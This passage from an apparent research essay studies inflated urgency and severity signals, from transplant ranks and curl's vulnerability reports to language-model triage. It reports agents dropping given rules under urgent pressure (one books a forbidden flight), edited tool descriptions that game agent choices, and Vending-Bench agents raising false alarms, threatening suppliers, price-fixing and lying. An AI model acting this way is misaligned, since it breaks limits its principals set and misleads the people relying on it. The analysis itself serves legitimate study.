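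Doctors soon used both devices far more often. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compares high-urgency candidates not on ECMO from the four years before the change with those from the four years after it. The share with a balloon pump rose from 12% to 42%. In *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP*, the share of recipients on ECMO at transplant rose from 1.4% to 5.8%.

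These increases are large, but they don't measure gaming. Some patients who would once have received an implanted pump probably received a temporary device instead, because the new rules favored it. The balloon pump is also fairly easy to use, and some patients can walk and exercise with it in place, according to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review of the reform's effects. The review mentions the suggestion that doctors' own preferences drove the increase.

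Health outcomes do not show whether the urgent levels took in healthier patients, either. Among high-urgency candidates, time on the waiting list fell from 71 days to 19, and deaths while waiting fell from 19% to 7%. About 85% of recipients were alive three years after their transplant, much the same as before. The new system may have reached the sickest people sooner, but deaths would also fall if the urgent levels had taken in healthier patients, and a shorter wait leaves less time in which to die. Liver researchers could check each patient's level against a blood score that did not depend on the doctor's choice of treatment, but these heart comparisons have no equivalent.

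*Impact of the new heart allocation policy* followed patients whom devices such as balloon pumps generally do not help: those with certain stiff or thickened heart muscles or heart defects from birth. Most were at level 4 when they joined the transplant list, but they tended to be at the more urgent level 2 by the time of their transplant, apparently because doctors had given them balloon pumps. This is hard to see as ordinary treatment. Still, a ranking based on devices puts patients at a disadvantage if the devices cannot help them, and their doctors may have felt that they were correcting a flaw in the rules.

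Doctors can also ask a regional board to treat a patient as more urgent than the standard criteria allow. The reform's additional levels were supposed to make these exceptions rarer, but exceptions rose to between 30% and 40% of listings, according to *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*. Boards approved more than 95% of requests. Patients with exceptions were less likely to die while waiting than patients who met the standard criteria, which suggests doctors were overstating the urgency of the exception cases.

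*Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* complicates that conclusion by reporting results by level. At levels 1 and 2, patients with exceptions died less often than others at the same level, but much more often than patients at the levels below. At levels 3 and 4, they died more often than patients who met the standard criteria. Patients with exceptions were therefore ranked roughly correctly, and moving them down would have made the ranking less accurate. The approval rate above 95% could mean that the board checks very little or that most requests were reasonable.

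### Severity labels on bug reports

Labels can be unreliable even if they don't drift upward. *On the unreliability of bug severity data* (Tian, Ali and colleagues, 2016) examined duplicate bug reports, which describe the same fault, from the software projects OpenOffice, Mozilla and Eclipse. About half of the duplicates had inconsistent severity labels.

There was only one fault, so a real difference in the fault cannot explain the disagreement. Vague definitions, careless reporting, or a few people exaggerating to get a quicker fix could have caused it. A team with similar records could check whether the higher label usually came from the person waiting for the fix. If people with and without a stake in the repair gave the higher label equally often, clearer definitions would be a better remedy than penalties.

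### How far the comparison extends to AI agents

Most of the exaggeration in the wartime and transplant cases was on someone else's behalf. Supply officers wanted their programs to succeed, and doctors wanted their patients to live. An AI agent also acts for a principal, so it could exaggerate in a similar way without wanting anything for itself. But people bring these loyalties to the job and have careers to protect, while an agent has no career or patient of its own. Whether it pushes its principal's requests too hard depends on its training and instructions. An agent whose score falls when a request is late, but not when it raises a false alarm, may resemble the official who rated everything A-1 to avoid blame. The historical cases offer only an analogy, however, and cannot establish that agents behave this way.

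The human senders also had to do some work to exaggerate. A hospital needed an ICU bed or a balloon pump to raise a patient's rank, and a manufacturer had to fill out an application. Thousands of people did so anyway. An agent can mark a request "P0" with almost no effort and can send requests all day, so agents with the same incentive could fill the top priority level much faster than people did.

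Agents are also likely to make the same changes at the same time. Suppose the team that receives 100 requests a day gets an equal share from each of 20 people, who flag 10% of their routine requests as urgent. If one person starts flagging half of theirs, the average number of flagged requests rises from 14.5 to 16.4. The team can handle 20, so no urgent request waits. If the senders are instead agents built on one model, and an update makes them all flag half of their routine requests, the average rises to 52.5 and only about 38% of the urgent requests get prompt attention. Human habits can also spread widely, as they did among wartime supply officers, but they usually take longer.

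This uniformity lets another update correct every agent at once. It also makes motives easier to study. Snyder had to rely on a national reform and compare different patients before and after it, whereas a team can give an agent exactly the same requests many times and change only the reward.

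## What receivers do when too much is marked urgent

Most people respond to fewer alarms when they expect more of them to be false. The arithmetic for the team with 100 requests a day left this out and assumed that receivers treat every flag alike. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit called probability matching. Someone who expects six alarms in ten to be true responds to about six in ten. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-none strategy.

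Probability matching makes inflation harmful sooner. Suppose the team estimates how many of the flagged requests are urgent and responds promptly to that many, chosen at random. It then fills the rest of its 20 places at random from all the remaining requests, flagged or not.

| Share of non-urgent requests flagged | Urgent requests handled promptly if the team takes all flags first | Urgent requests handled promptly if the team matches probabilities |
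|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | about 45% |
| 50% | about 38% | about 24% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

Five requests a day are urgent, so the team responds to five flags a day, however many requests are flagged. It doesn't know which flagged requests are urgent, so it picks the five at random. When senders flag 10% of the non-urgent requests, an urgent one has about a 34% chance of being among those five and a small chance of being handled in one of the team's remaining slots. The team therefore neglects more than half of the urgent requests, even though it has room for every flagged one. It would do better to handle all the flagged requests first. In practice, people can also read a request before deciding, so they will usually choose better than at random.

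*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. This is what one would expect if people who have sat through many false warnings take shelter less often. However, the study did not observe people ignoring warnings, and areas can differ in ways that statistical controls miss.

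Hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions has a similar problem. A review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. A doctor may reasonably override an alert about a drug interaction they already know about and are watching for. The figures show that some alerts seldom change a prescription, but they don't distinguish reasonable overrides from those made out of habit.

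The same difficulty arises when people supervise AI agents. A coding agent typically asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and each prompt is a request for attention. Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of these prompts, and it warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop reviewing carefully what they approve. The approval rate alone does not show fatigue, because an attentive user would also approve 93% of prompts if 93% of the commands were acceptable. A better test would insert a few commands that users ought to refuse and count how many they catch.

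### The curl project

The software project curl shows what happens to a small group of receivers over many months. Its program and library for transferring data have an estimated 30 billion installations, in products from phones to cars. A few maintainers assess every report of a security flaw and rate each confirmed flaw LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL.

For several years, the curl project paid a bounty for reports of security flaws. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, gives the amounts as $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg told the audience, "that's why every report is labeled critical." He was surely exaggerating a little, but the bounty did give people a reason to overstate severity. AI tools had also removed most of the effort that used to discourage weak reports, because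 anyone could ask a chatbot to find a flaw and make it sound horrible. One report from May 2025 described an attack on a function that did not exist in curl and included a faked debugging session. Stenberg estimated that the share of reports identifying real security flaws had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

The maintainers tried several remedies aimed at the senders. They made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. They banned offenders, but an offender could open a new account the next day. Publishing the worst reports to embarrass their senders helped somewhat. Finally, the project stopped paying for reports, with January 31, 2026 as the last day of the bounty (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*).

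It is hard to say how well ending the bounty worked. In early February, according to Brockmeier, Stenberg thought it might not make much difference. Three weeks later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially". But the project had also moved its reporting from the platform HackerOne to GitHub when it ended the bounty, and some senders may not have found the new address. On March 1 the project went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

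The reports then returned in greater numbers and were much better. In April, Stenberg (2026) put the recent rate at about double that of 2025 in *High-Quality Chaos*. Maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, and a larger share of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Almost every reporter now used AI. The bounty ended, the platform changes occurred and AI tools improved at around the same time, so any of these could have helped eliminate the worthless reports.

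Better reports did not mean less work. At the rate Stenberg gave in the talk, three to five of every 100 reports in 2025 would have been real. At the new rate, a period that brought 100 reports then would bring 200, with 30 or more real vulnerabilities, at least six times as many. These estimates are rough, but the increase is clear enough. Each confirmed vulnerability also creates work that a rejected report does not, because someone has to write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, and publish an advisory that explains it to users.

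Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that by late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. His weekly email of May 18, 2026 mentions 18 reports in one 24-hour period, as many as had arrived in two months two years earlier. He was spending almost all his working days on the reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for the project. Yet the maintainers had rated every vulnerability of recent years LOW or MEDIUM, and the last one rated HIGH was from October 2023.

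So the channel was overloaded when its reports were unusually accurate. Ending a bounty weakens the motive to invent or exaggerate flaws, but it gives no one a reason to withhold true reports of minor ones. Stenberg argues in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts that ignoring AI-written reports would not help either, because many describe real vulnerabilities and users would remain exposed. AI tools can also try an almost endless number of unusual combinations of curl's options, and many of the flaws they find would rarely cause trouble in real use. A project in this position needs more people, a higher threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, or a slower intake.

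### Closing the channel and dividing it

In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the curl project would slow the intake by accepting no vulnerability reports from July 1 until the morning of August 3. Customers with paid support contracts would still get help, and the public trackers for ordinary bugs and code changes stayed open. Stenberg said that if there were an emergency, the maintainers would read about it in August.

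The closure went ahead and caused no visible harm. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, recalled ignoring one report that reached his private email in July. The maintainers rested, reviewed code that had been waiting, and improved the documentation. No worried company bought a support contract to get around the closure. Stenberg could not yet rule out that attackers had exploited something during the month, though he thought it unlikely.

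In his weekly email of August 8, 2026, Stenberg wrote that seven reports had arrived in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability of low severity, although everyone had expected a pile of delayed reports in August. Some people who found flaws in July may have lost interest or reported them elsewhere. The relief did not last, and other security teams that Stenberg belonged to, which had kept accepting reports, saw little change in the large number they received.

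A closed inbox shuts out urgent and trivial reports alike. On September 15, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. According to Stenberg, the security team confirmed it within hours despite months of overload, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg (2026) noted before the release that it was only the third flaw curl had rated HIGH since 2021. If the report had come on July 2, the reporting form would have been closed for another month.

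In October the maintainers divided the channel by severity. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities now go in the public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess and fix them, and only HIGH and CRITICAL ones stay private on HackerOne. Each report takes as much work as before, but more people can share that work. The drawback is that attackers also see the less severe flaws earlier.

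Some people objected that a researcher might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it. Stenberg thought this unlikely because it was "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. He gave no count, but he and his colleagues have handled well over a thousand reports. Random mistakes would fall in both directions, so his experience suggests a consistent upward bias. It doesn't show whether reporters exaggerate to get credit or money, or honestly prefer to be safe when a flaw's consequences are unclear.

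The curl maintainers considered dismissing all LOW vulnerabilities but found that they could not. Publicly known flaws receive an identifier in a catalog called CVE, which security tools and companies rely on. If the maintainers refuse to list a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal, and another organization can list it. They have instead begun to raise the threshold for what counts as a vulnerability and treat more of the far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs.

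An AI system soon tested the new threshold. In November, curl's maintainers received results from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service they had enrolled in that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. The first email reported 45 vulnerabilities, one MEDIUM and 44 LOW. Stenberg filed them over several days to avoid overwhelming the team. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all LOW. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The last finding was wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

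The scanner therefore found something worth fixing in 41 of 45 cases, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by the project's standard. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of these reports, compared with about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year, partly because the project's threshold was stricter. The scanner gave all but one finding the lowest severity level, so it hardly exaggerated severity. Labeling bugs as vulnerabilities was what created extra work, because even a LOW vulnerability needs an advisory and a catalog entry. A team looking for inflated signals therefore has more reason to check the labels that trigger extra work than the highest severity ratings.

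The reporters were mostly people using AI tools, not agents competing for attention inside a company, and the maintainers had no authority over them. An employer could limit how many reports its own agents file. But the reports show how easily AI can fill a channel, even when most of what it sends is true.

### Withdrawing from shared chat

Receivers who cannot close a channel may stop reading it or move their conversations elsewhere. Qadri and colleagues studied a workplace agent they call Team Agent, which provoked both reactions. One user learned early on not to trust it and began to ignore it. Another instead felt obliged to "watch its every action", which took up the attention the agent was supposed to save.

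Some of the agent's messages were hard to ignore. When it saw people debating in a chat, it sometimes suggested that they meet to settle the matter. One participant pointed out that this put colleagues in the awkward position of having to turn down a meeting neither had wanted. The agent also added emoji reactions to conversations. Colleagues used such reactions to show that they had seen a message or dealt with a problem, so they wondered what the agent's reactions meant.

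Several participants set up or moved to private chats without the agent. One did so for sensitive discussions about hiring, and another to preserve a sense of autonomy. A third speculated that the whole team was using its shared chat less. Excessive messages were not the only reason, since people also felt watched and some disliked the agent's private messages about their tone. The researchers deliberately interviewed both enthusiasts and critics, so the study can't be used to estimate how common withdrawal was.

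Leaving a shared chat for private ones can harm colleagues who did not cause the problem. Someone who asks for help in the shared chat then reaches fewer readers, even if they marked the request's urgency accurately. People outside the private chats also cannot use what is said there, and neither can the agent, which works from the conversations it can see.

The agent did better as a reader. One participant had posted a design document that nobody noticed in the busy chat. A month later, a technical lead asked the agent for an interesting design document. The agent found that one, and the lead approved it. AI systems that read crowded channels for people may find important messages that people miss. How reliably they do this depends on how they respond to messages that only sound important.

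### AI systems as readers of urgency

Urgent wording can make an AI system more willing to break a rule, even though the system does not tire of alarms the way a person does. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tested agents on travel planning, web tasks, tool use and a medical scenario. They added strict rules to the tasks and, in the high-pressure condition, made requests that conflicted with them. In one example, the user urgently needed to reach Tokyo by 9:00, but a rule forbade air travel. The agent searched for trains and found the fastest would arrive five hours late. After several more attempts, it reasoned that the urgency justified an exception and decided to book a flight.

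| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Tasks completed, low pressure | Tasks completed, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 55% | 61% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 47% | 66% | 59% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 33% | 12% | 12% |

The first two columns give the average share of applicable rules the agent satisfied at each step. GPT-4o completed more tasks as its compliance fell, partly because the scoring counted a task as complete even if the agent broke a rule to finish it. A justified refusal also counted as success when no permissible solution existed.

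The high-pressure tasks combined urgent wording with conditions that made it difficult or impossible to satisfy both the user and the rules, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the wording. The Tokyo example comes closer to isolating it, because without the urgency cues the agent faced the same deadlock and refused to book a flight. But that is a single illustrative case, and the models are old enough that current ones may behave differently.

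Reminding the agents of the rules did little to reduce the effect. With prominent, repeated safety instructions, GPT-4o's compliance still dropped by 17 percentage points under pressure. When Jiang and Tang had it criticize its own plan before acting, the drop was 18 points. A design that hid urgent messages and failed attempts from the part of the system that made the plan worked better. It reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 22 points to about 13, but GPT-4o's only from 17 to 15. Because the design hid both, this result does not isolate the effect of urgency either.

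Assertive wording can also affect which tools an agent chooses. Agents often choose from a list of tools by reading short descriptions, usually written by the tools' developers. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih and colleagues, 2025) edited these descriptions without changing the tools. With suitable edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a tool more than ten times as often as with its original description. Some edits simply asserted that the tool was effective and that the agent should call it whenever possible. This result applies to urgency flags only by analogy, since a tool description is not a request for urgent help. But the developer is in much the same position as a sender with a priority flag, because the developer gains from being chosen and the model cannot check the claim from the text alone.

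Developers have also inflated their instructions to models, often using capitals and words such as "CRITICAL" to make earlier models follow an instruction they tended to overlook. In its prompting guidance for later Claude models, Anthropic warns that such emphasis can now make them use a tool too often, and recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". The sender and receiver share a goal in this case, and the emphasis became excessive because the receiver changed. An organization that replaces the model behind its inbox could likewise find that old labels have a stronger or weaker effect.

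A simple experiment could measure how priority signals affect a machine reader. It would give a model the same set of requests many times, add "urgent" to a randomly chosen few, and record how far those requests move up the order in which the model handles them. A second version would first show the model a history in which most urgent labels had been false. If the model adapts as people do, it should move the flagged requests up less after seeing that history.

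The history matters because many AI systems start each conversation without a record of previous ones. An engineer who has answered ten false alarms from the same sender will hesitate over the next message, but an AI model that sees only that message can't take the false alarms into account unless its operator supplies the sender's track record. Kartik's model, described earlier, predicts more exaggeration when some receivers take claims at face value. If machine readers respond to urgent wording and keep no record of false alarms, exaggeration could keep working longer than it would with tired human readers, and agents that learn from their results would be more likely to keep using it.

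## How language models misjudge severity and urgency

Language models can overstate severity even when they are rating other people's problems and have no request of their own to move up a queue. Researchers have tested them in this role with bug reports and patients' symptoms.

### Scores for security flaws

The most detailed evidence comes from bug bounty reports like those that curl received. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) had eight language models score 240 such reports on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An assessor fills in eight fields, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much confidential data the flaw exposes, and a fixed formula turns them into a score. Scores below 4 are Low, 4 to 6.9 Medium, 7 to 8.9 High, and 9 or more Critical. The reports came from the platform Huntr, where the vendor and the person who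 reported the flaw had already agreed on all eight fields.

The models ranged from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to small ones that a company could run on its own machines. Feng and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt: a plain request for a score, a request with reasoning steps, a request with a worked example (few-shot prompting), and a request with both. DeepSeek-R1 reasons without being told to, so it received only the two prompts without reasoning steps. That left 30 combinations of model and prompt.

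The best combinations assigned the right level to 49.58% of reports, compared with 39.17% for answering "Medium" every time. One small model reached 56.25% after training on about 4,000 other reports, but the researchers chose its training settings by checking results on the same 240 test reports, which inflates the figure.

Most of the errors were upward. Every combination scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and one did so for 91%. These figures include even slight overestimates, but between 5% and 42% of predictions, depending on the combination, were at least two levels off, such as a Low flaw scored as High. There was at least one exception to the upward pattern, a combination that scored 47.9% of reports too low, about as many as it scored too high.

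With few-shot prompts, no model recognized more than one of the 25 Low reports, and the models rated between 75 and 123 reports High when the correct number was 77. A vendor that relied on the worst model would have had 60% more High reports than it should have.

Although a poor rater will tend to overrate Low reports because there is little room below them, the drift toward High was specific to the language models. Feng and colleagues also tested a simple statistical program that predicted severity from the words in a report, and it put most reports under Medium.

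### Three misreadings

Feng and colleagues looked for the causes by studying the models' explanations for four reports and testing one recurring error on an example from the CVSS specification. They found three misreadings, all of which raise the score.

The models treated possible harm as actual harm. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and, for instance, plant login keys. The agreed rating for loss of confidentiality was "none", because the flaw disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated that loss "high". DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that overwriting files could let an attacker run code, and that running code could expose data. Both inferences were plausible, but the report had shown only that an attacker could overwrite files.

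The models also mistook the size of an impact for the breadth of an attacker's access. The CVSS field called "scope" records whether an attack reaches something outside the authority that governs the vulnerable program. In one example from the specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word compromises all of a computer's system files. Scope is unchanged because Word and those files come under the same authority, but all eight models answered that it had changed. A change of scope switches the calculation to a formula that gives higher scores.

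When a report left out information, the models defaulted to the worst case. For example, a report on a software library may not specify whether attackers can reach the faulty function over the internet or only from the same computer. The models' output often noted that a report was incomplete and then rated it more severe, and GPT-4o's output explicitly described this as conservative.

Feng and colleagues link the missing Low ratings to the evidence each rating requires. One plausible route to serious harm is enough to support a high rating, but a low rating requires showing that no such route exists, and a report rarely contains the evidence for that. A reporter who finds a way to overwrite a file will describe what an attacker might do next, but has little reason to list the attacks that would fail. A careful reader with only the report may therefore be unable to justify "Low", even if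 it is correct.

An agent that flags problems at work would face the same difficulty. It can easily describe how an unfamiliar error in a log might lead to an outage. To call the error harmless, it would have to know which systems depend on the failing component, and it may not have access to those systems.

Reporters also have the same reason to exaggerate as those who wrote to curl, since bounties usually rise with severity. A language model that takes their claims at face value is like the credulous receiver in Kartik's model, except that it also issues its own rating. The next reader then sees an exaggerated rating from a language model with no stake in the bounty, which may be more convincing than the reporter's own claim.

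The explanation is less well supported than the finding that models overrate severity, because it rests on a few cases and nobody has counted the three misreadings across all 240 reports. The rule on missing information is also less clear than the other two. Feng and colleagues read CVSS as telling assessors to score only what the evidence supports, but the CVSS user guide recommends scoring library code for a "reasonable worst case". Some of the models' caution may therefore have been correct.

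### A newer model and a scanner

Most of the eight models were old by the time the study appeared in October 2026. Feng and colleagues did not run newer ones on the full set, but they tried Claude Opus 5.5 on four reports, giving it the CVSS specification and a calculation tool. It computed every score correctly and got the Word example right, though it may have memorized that answer from the published specification.

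Claude Opus 5.5 inferred harm that a report did not claim. The report described a website that let users change an account's email address without entering the password. The model reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, and scored the flaw 6.1. The score fell to 4.2 when the researchers rearranged the report to separate the reporter's claims from the demonstrated effect. It was 2.4 for an earlier version, which stated that the reporter had not claimed a takeover.

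Whether 6.1 was too high depends on which published score it is compared with. The US National Vulnerability Database gives the flaw 3.5, but the score agreed on Huntr was 8.1 because it included the takeover. By the standard used for the 240 reports, the newer model underrated the flaw. The two published scores differed for three of the four reports, so some of the older models' "errors" may also have been reasonable disagreements.

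Anthropic's scanner gave almost all of its findings in curl's code the lowest severity level, so not all AI systems avoid low ratings. One possible reason is that the scanner could examine the code and rule out some of the worse outcomes, while the models in the study had only the reports.

### Patients and test results

If models overrate because they lack evidence that nothing worse is wrong, they should overrate less when they have it. We can check this against a medical study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians. Each case came in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results and vital signs. The tool chose one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency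 department. The researchers also varied details such as the patient's race and sex, for 960 responses in all. The table covers the cases with a single correct level.

| | Symptoms and history only | With test results and vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Nonurgent cases rated too urgent | 95.3% | 34.4% |
| Emergencies rated too low | 46.9% | 56.2% |

The extra findings helped in the case of a young man with a sore throat. Given only his symptoms, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 responses. When it also had a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, it recommended monitoring at home every time. These results provided the evidence against a serious problem that a low rating requires.

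Extra findings could lead the tool to underestimate an emergency. For a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the tool always recommended the emergency department when given symptoms alone. When it also had laboratory results, 5 of 16 responses recommended a visit within 24 to 48 hours instead, and one of those called the patient's potassium and creatinine levels reassuring. Across all emergencies, though, the difference between responses with and without the extra findings was small enough to be due to chance.

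Across both versions, the tool overrated about 65% of nonurgent cases and underrated about 52% of emergencies, so its ratings clustered toward the middle of the scale. The figure for emergencies comes from only two conditions, ketoacidosis and a severe asthma attack, and asthma accounted for most of the errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the tool did not underrate the emergency in any of its 128 responses.

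When ratings crowd toward the middle, urgent requests are missed and must compete with routine ones, whereas false alarms dilute the top level. The tool never sent a nonurgent patient to the emergency department, so it did not cause that dilution. Suppose the team with 100 requests a day had a rater that flagged 48% of its five urgent requests and none of the others. Every flag would be correct, but the team would promptly handle only about 58% of its urgent requests, because the missed ones would compete with routine requests for the remaining places. By contrast, a 10% rate of false flags delayed no urgent request.

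Other medical studies differ on the direction of the errors. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with physicians on 39,375 cases from a Greek hospital. On average, every model rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, by 0.15 to 0.74 of a level on a five-level scale. The physicians had seen the patients, while the models had only the notes. Some notes lacked vital signs, mainly in clearly mild cases where staff had not taken a full set, so the models may have lacked evidence that those cases were mild.

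An organization that checks only whether a model's ratings are too high on average could also miss dangerous errors. The fast version of GPT-5 rated patients slightly more urgent overall than physicians did, yet it predicted a hospital stay for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted.

Newer models do better, at least on written test questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three of them on respiratory questions, with 150 responses from each.

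| Model | Rated too urgent | Rated not urgent enough | High-risk cases rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.7% | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 7.3% | 13.3% | 22% |

All three rarely overrated cases, and the more serious problem was underrating high-risk ones. But *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026) found that six models generally recognized emergencies well and more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could be observed at home. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a broader review of AI triage tools, reports overrating in 8% to 29% of cases and underrating in 2% to 17%. These studies used different patients and definitions, so their figures do not show a trend, but they do show that AI systems do not always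 exaggerate.

A team that asks a second model to confirm a rating may not catch the first model's mistake, because different models can make the same one. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, had six models rate patients at five points during a conversation with a nurse. The ratings clustered at the middle levels, and the models agreed with one another more than with the correct answers. They picked out relevant facts from later in the conversation, but on average they rated the correct level as less likely as the conversation went on.

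### False emergencies in a simulated business

An agent working alone for weeks can misunderstand its own situation and raise an alarm about a problem that does not exist. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) recorded some extreme examples. In this benchmark, an agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, pays a fee of $2 a day, and has to order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash.

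In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent believed its order had arrived when it was still on the way, so its attempt to restock the machine failed. It also thought the business would fail after 10 days without sales. In fact, a run ended after 10 days of being unable to pay the daily fee, and the agent had plenty of money. It sent an "URGENT" message about imminent business failure to an executive team that did not exist, then declared the business closed.

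The simulation had no way to close the business, so the $2 fee continued. The agent took this for theft and wrote an email to the FBI's cybercrime division, with the subject line in capitals, reporting an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It later put the stolen total at $24, with $476 still in the account. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* reports that the emails were never sent.

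The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake in one run. The agent checked its inventory once, before an order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods arrived later, but the agent kept emailing the supplier every day. It first threatened legal action in 30 days, and eventually cut the deadline to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50, including $272.50 for the goods it thought were missing.

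Both agents wanted money back, but they do not appear to have exaggerated to gain an advantage over others. They acted on false beliefs that rechecking the inventory or the rules could have corrected. Even if those beliefs had been true, the agents' language would have been out of proportion, since a disputed fee of $2 a day would not normally justify a report to the FBI.

Misreading deliveries was common across models. Suppliers' emails gave an expected arrival date, and agents tried to restock that morning, although the goods might come later in the day. The models responded differently. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, treating its money as almost gone when about half remained. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing out commands as ordinary text instead of executing them. A mistake may lead to silence as easily as to alarm, depending on the model. Five runs per model are too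 few to establish how often either happens.

Full memory does not explain the breakdowns well, because when a model's memory filled had little correlation with when it stopped making sales. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview with Backlund and Petersson, a host suggested that repetition may have contributed, because the agent kept trying to quit and seeing the charge. Repetition would also fit the shrinking deadlines, but nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

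These episodes no longer happen on the benchmark. Backlund said in the interview that models "survive the full year all the time". The current version of the benchmark also has improved software around the model, so the improvement may not be entirely due to better models. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk named after the benchmark, Petersson (2026) reports different problems with later models, including price-fixing and lying to suppliers.

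Some of the dramatic language persisted after the breakdowns stopped. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real office shop run by newer Claude models, with a second agent as chief executive. This agent's messages urged the shopkeeper to "Build the empire" and mentioned "urgent service recovery" in connection with tungsten quotes, although the shop was only a small fridge in a corner. Anthropic called the tone perhaps a little too dramatic, but the agent did not invent an emergency.

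### What training might contribute

The studies above identify misreadings and missing evidence, but they do not establish why a model chooses the higher rating when unsure or describes small problems as disasters. Explanations that point to training remain conjecture.

Models may learn to write dramatic warnings from the text they train on. People write a great deal about data breaches, lawsuits and failed businesses, and very little about minor problems such as a slightly late delivery. A model that has begun a legal complaint may also continue in that style, which grows sterner with each notice. The emails from Claude 3.5 Haiku fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence because they were chosen for fitting it. A proper test would train copies of one model on texts that differ only in how they describe minor problems, then compare the copies' ratings of the same cases.

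Human feedback could have a similar effect. Developers often train models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. A judge who cannot check how severe a flaw is may prefer the answer that lists more dangers because it looks more thorough. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful caused many of the problems in its shop, but it was referring to business decisions that were too kind to customers. Researchers could test whether feedback also rewards needless alarm by asking people to compare answers that differ only in the severity they assign.

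A sender may also be blamed more for missing an emergency than for raising a false alarm. Suppose it loses M points for failing to flag an urgent request and F points for flagging one that isn't urgent. If it thinks a request has probability p of being urgent, it should flag the request when p is greater than F/(F + M). When the penalty for a miss is nine times the penalty for a false flag, the sender should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being urgent. Most of its flags may then be wrong, even if its probability estimates are accurate.

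This policy defeats its purpose when a miss draws far more blame than a false flag. In the team with 100 requests a day, a model that cannot tell the requests apart would give each a 5% chance of being urgent. If a miss drew more than 19 times as much blame as a false flag, the model would flag all 100, and the flags would have no effect. The calculation goes wrong because F includes the blame for a false flag but not the delay it causes to other people's requests.

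GPT-4o's remark about being conservative is consistent with this explanation, though a model's stated reason is not always what produced its answer. The medical results count against uneven blame as a complete explanation. A missed emergency is the worst mistake a triage system can make, so a model that had learned mainly to avoid blame should rarely underrate one. ChatGPT Health underrated the two emergencies in the main test in about half of its responses, and even the newer models underrated 8% to 22% of high-risk respiratory cases.

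## Agents that gain from overstating

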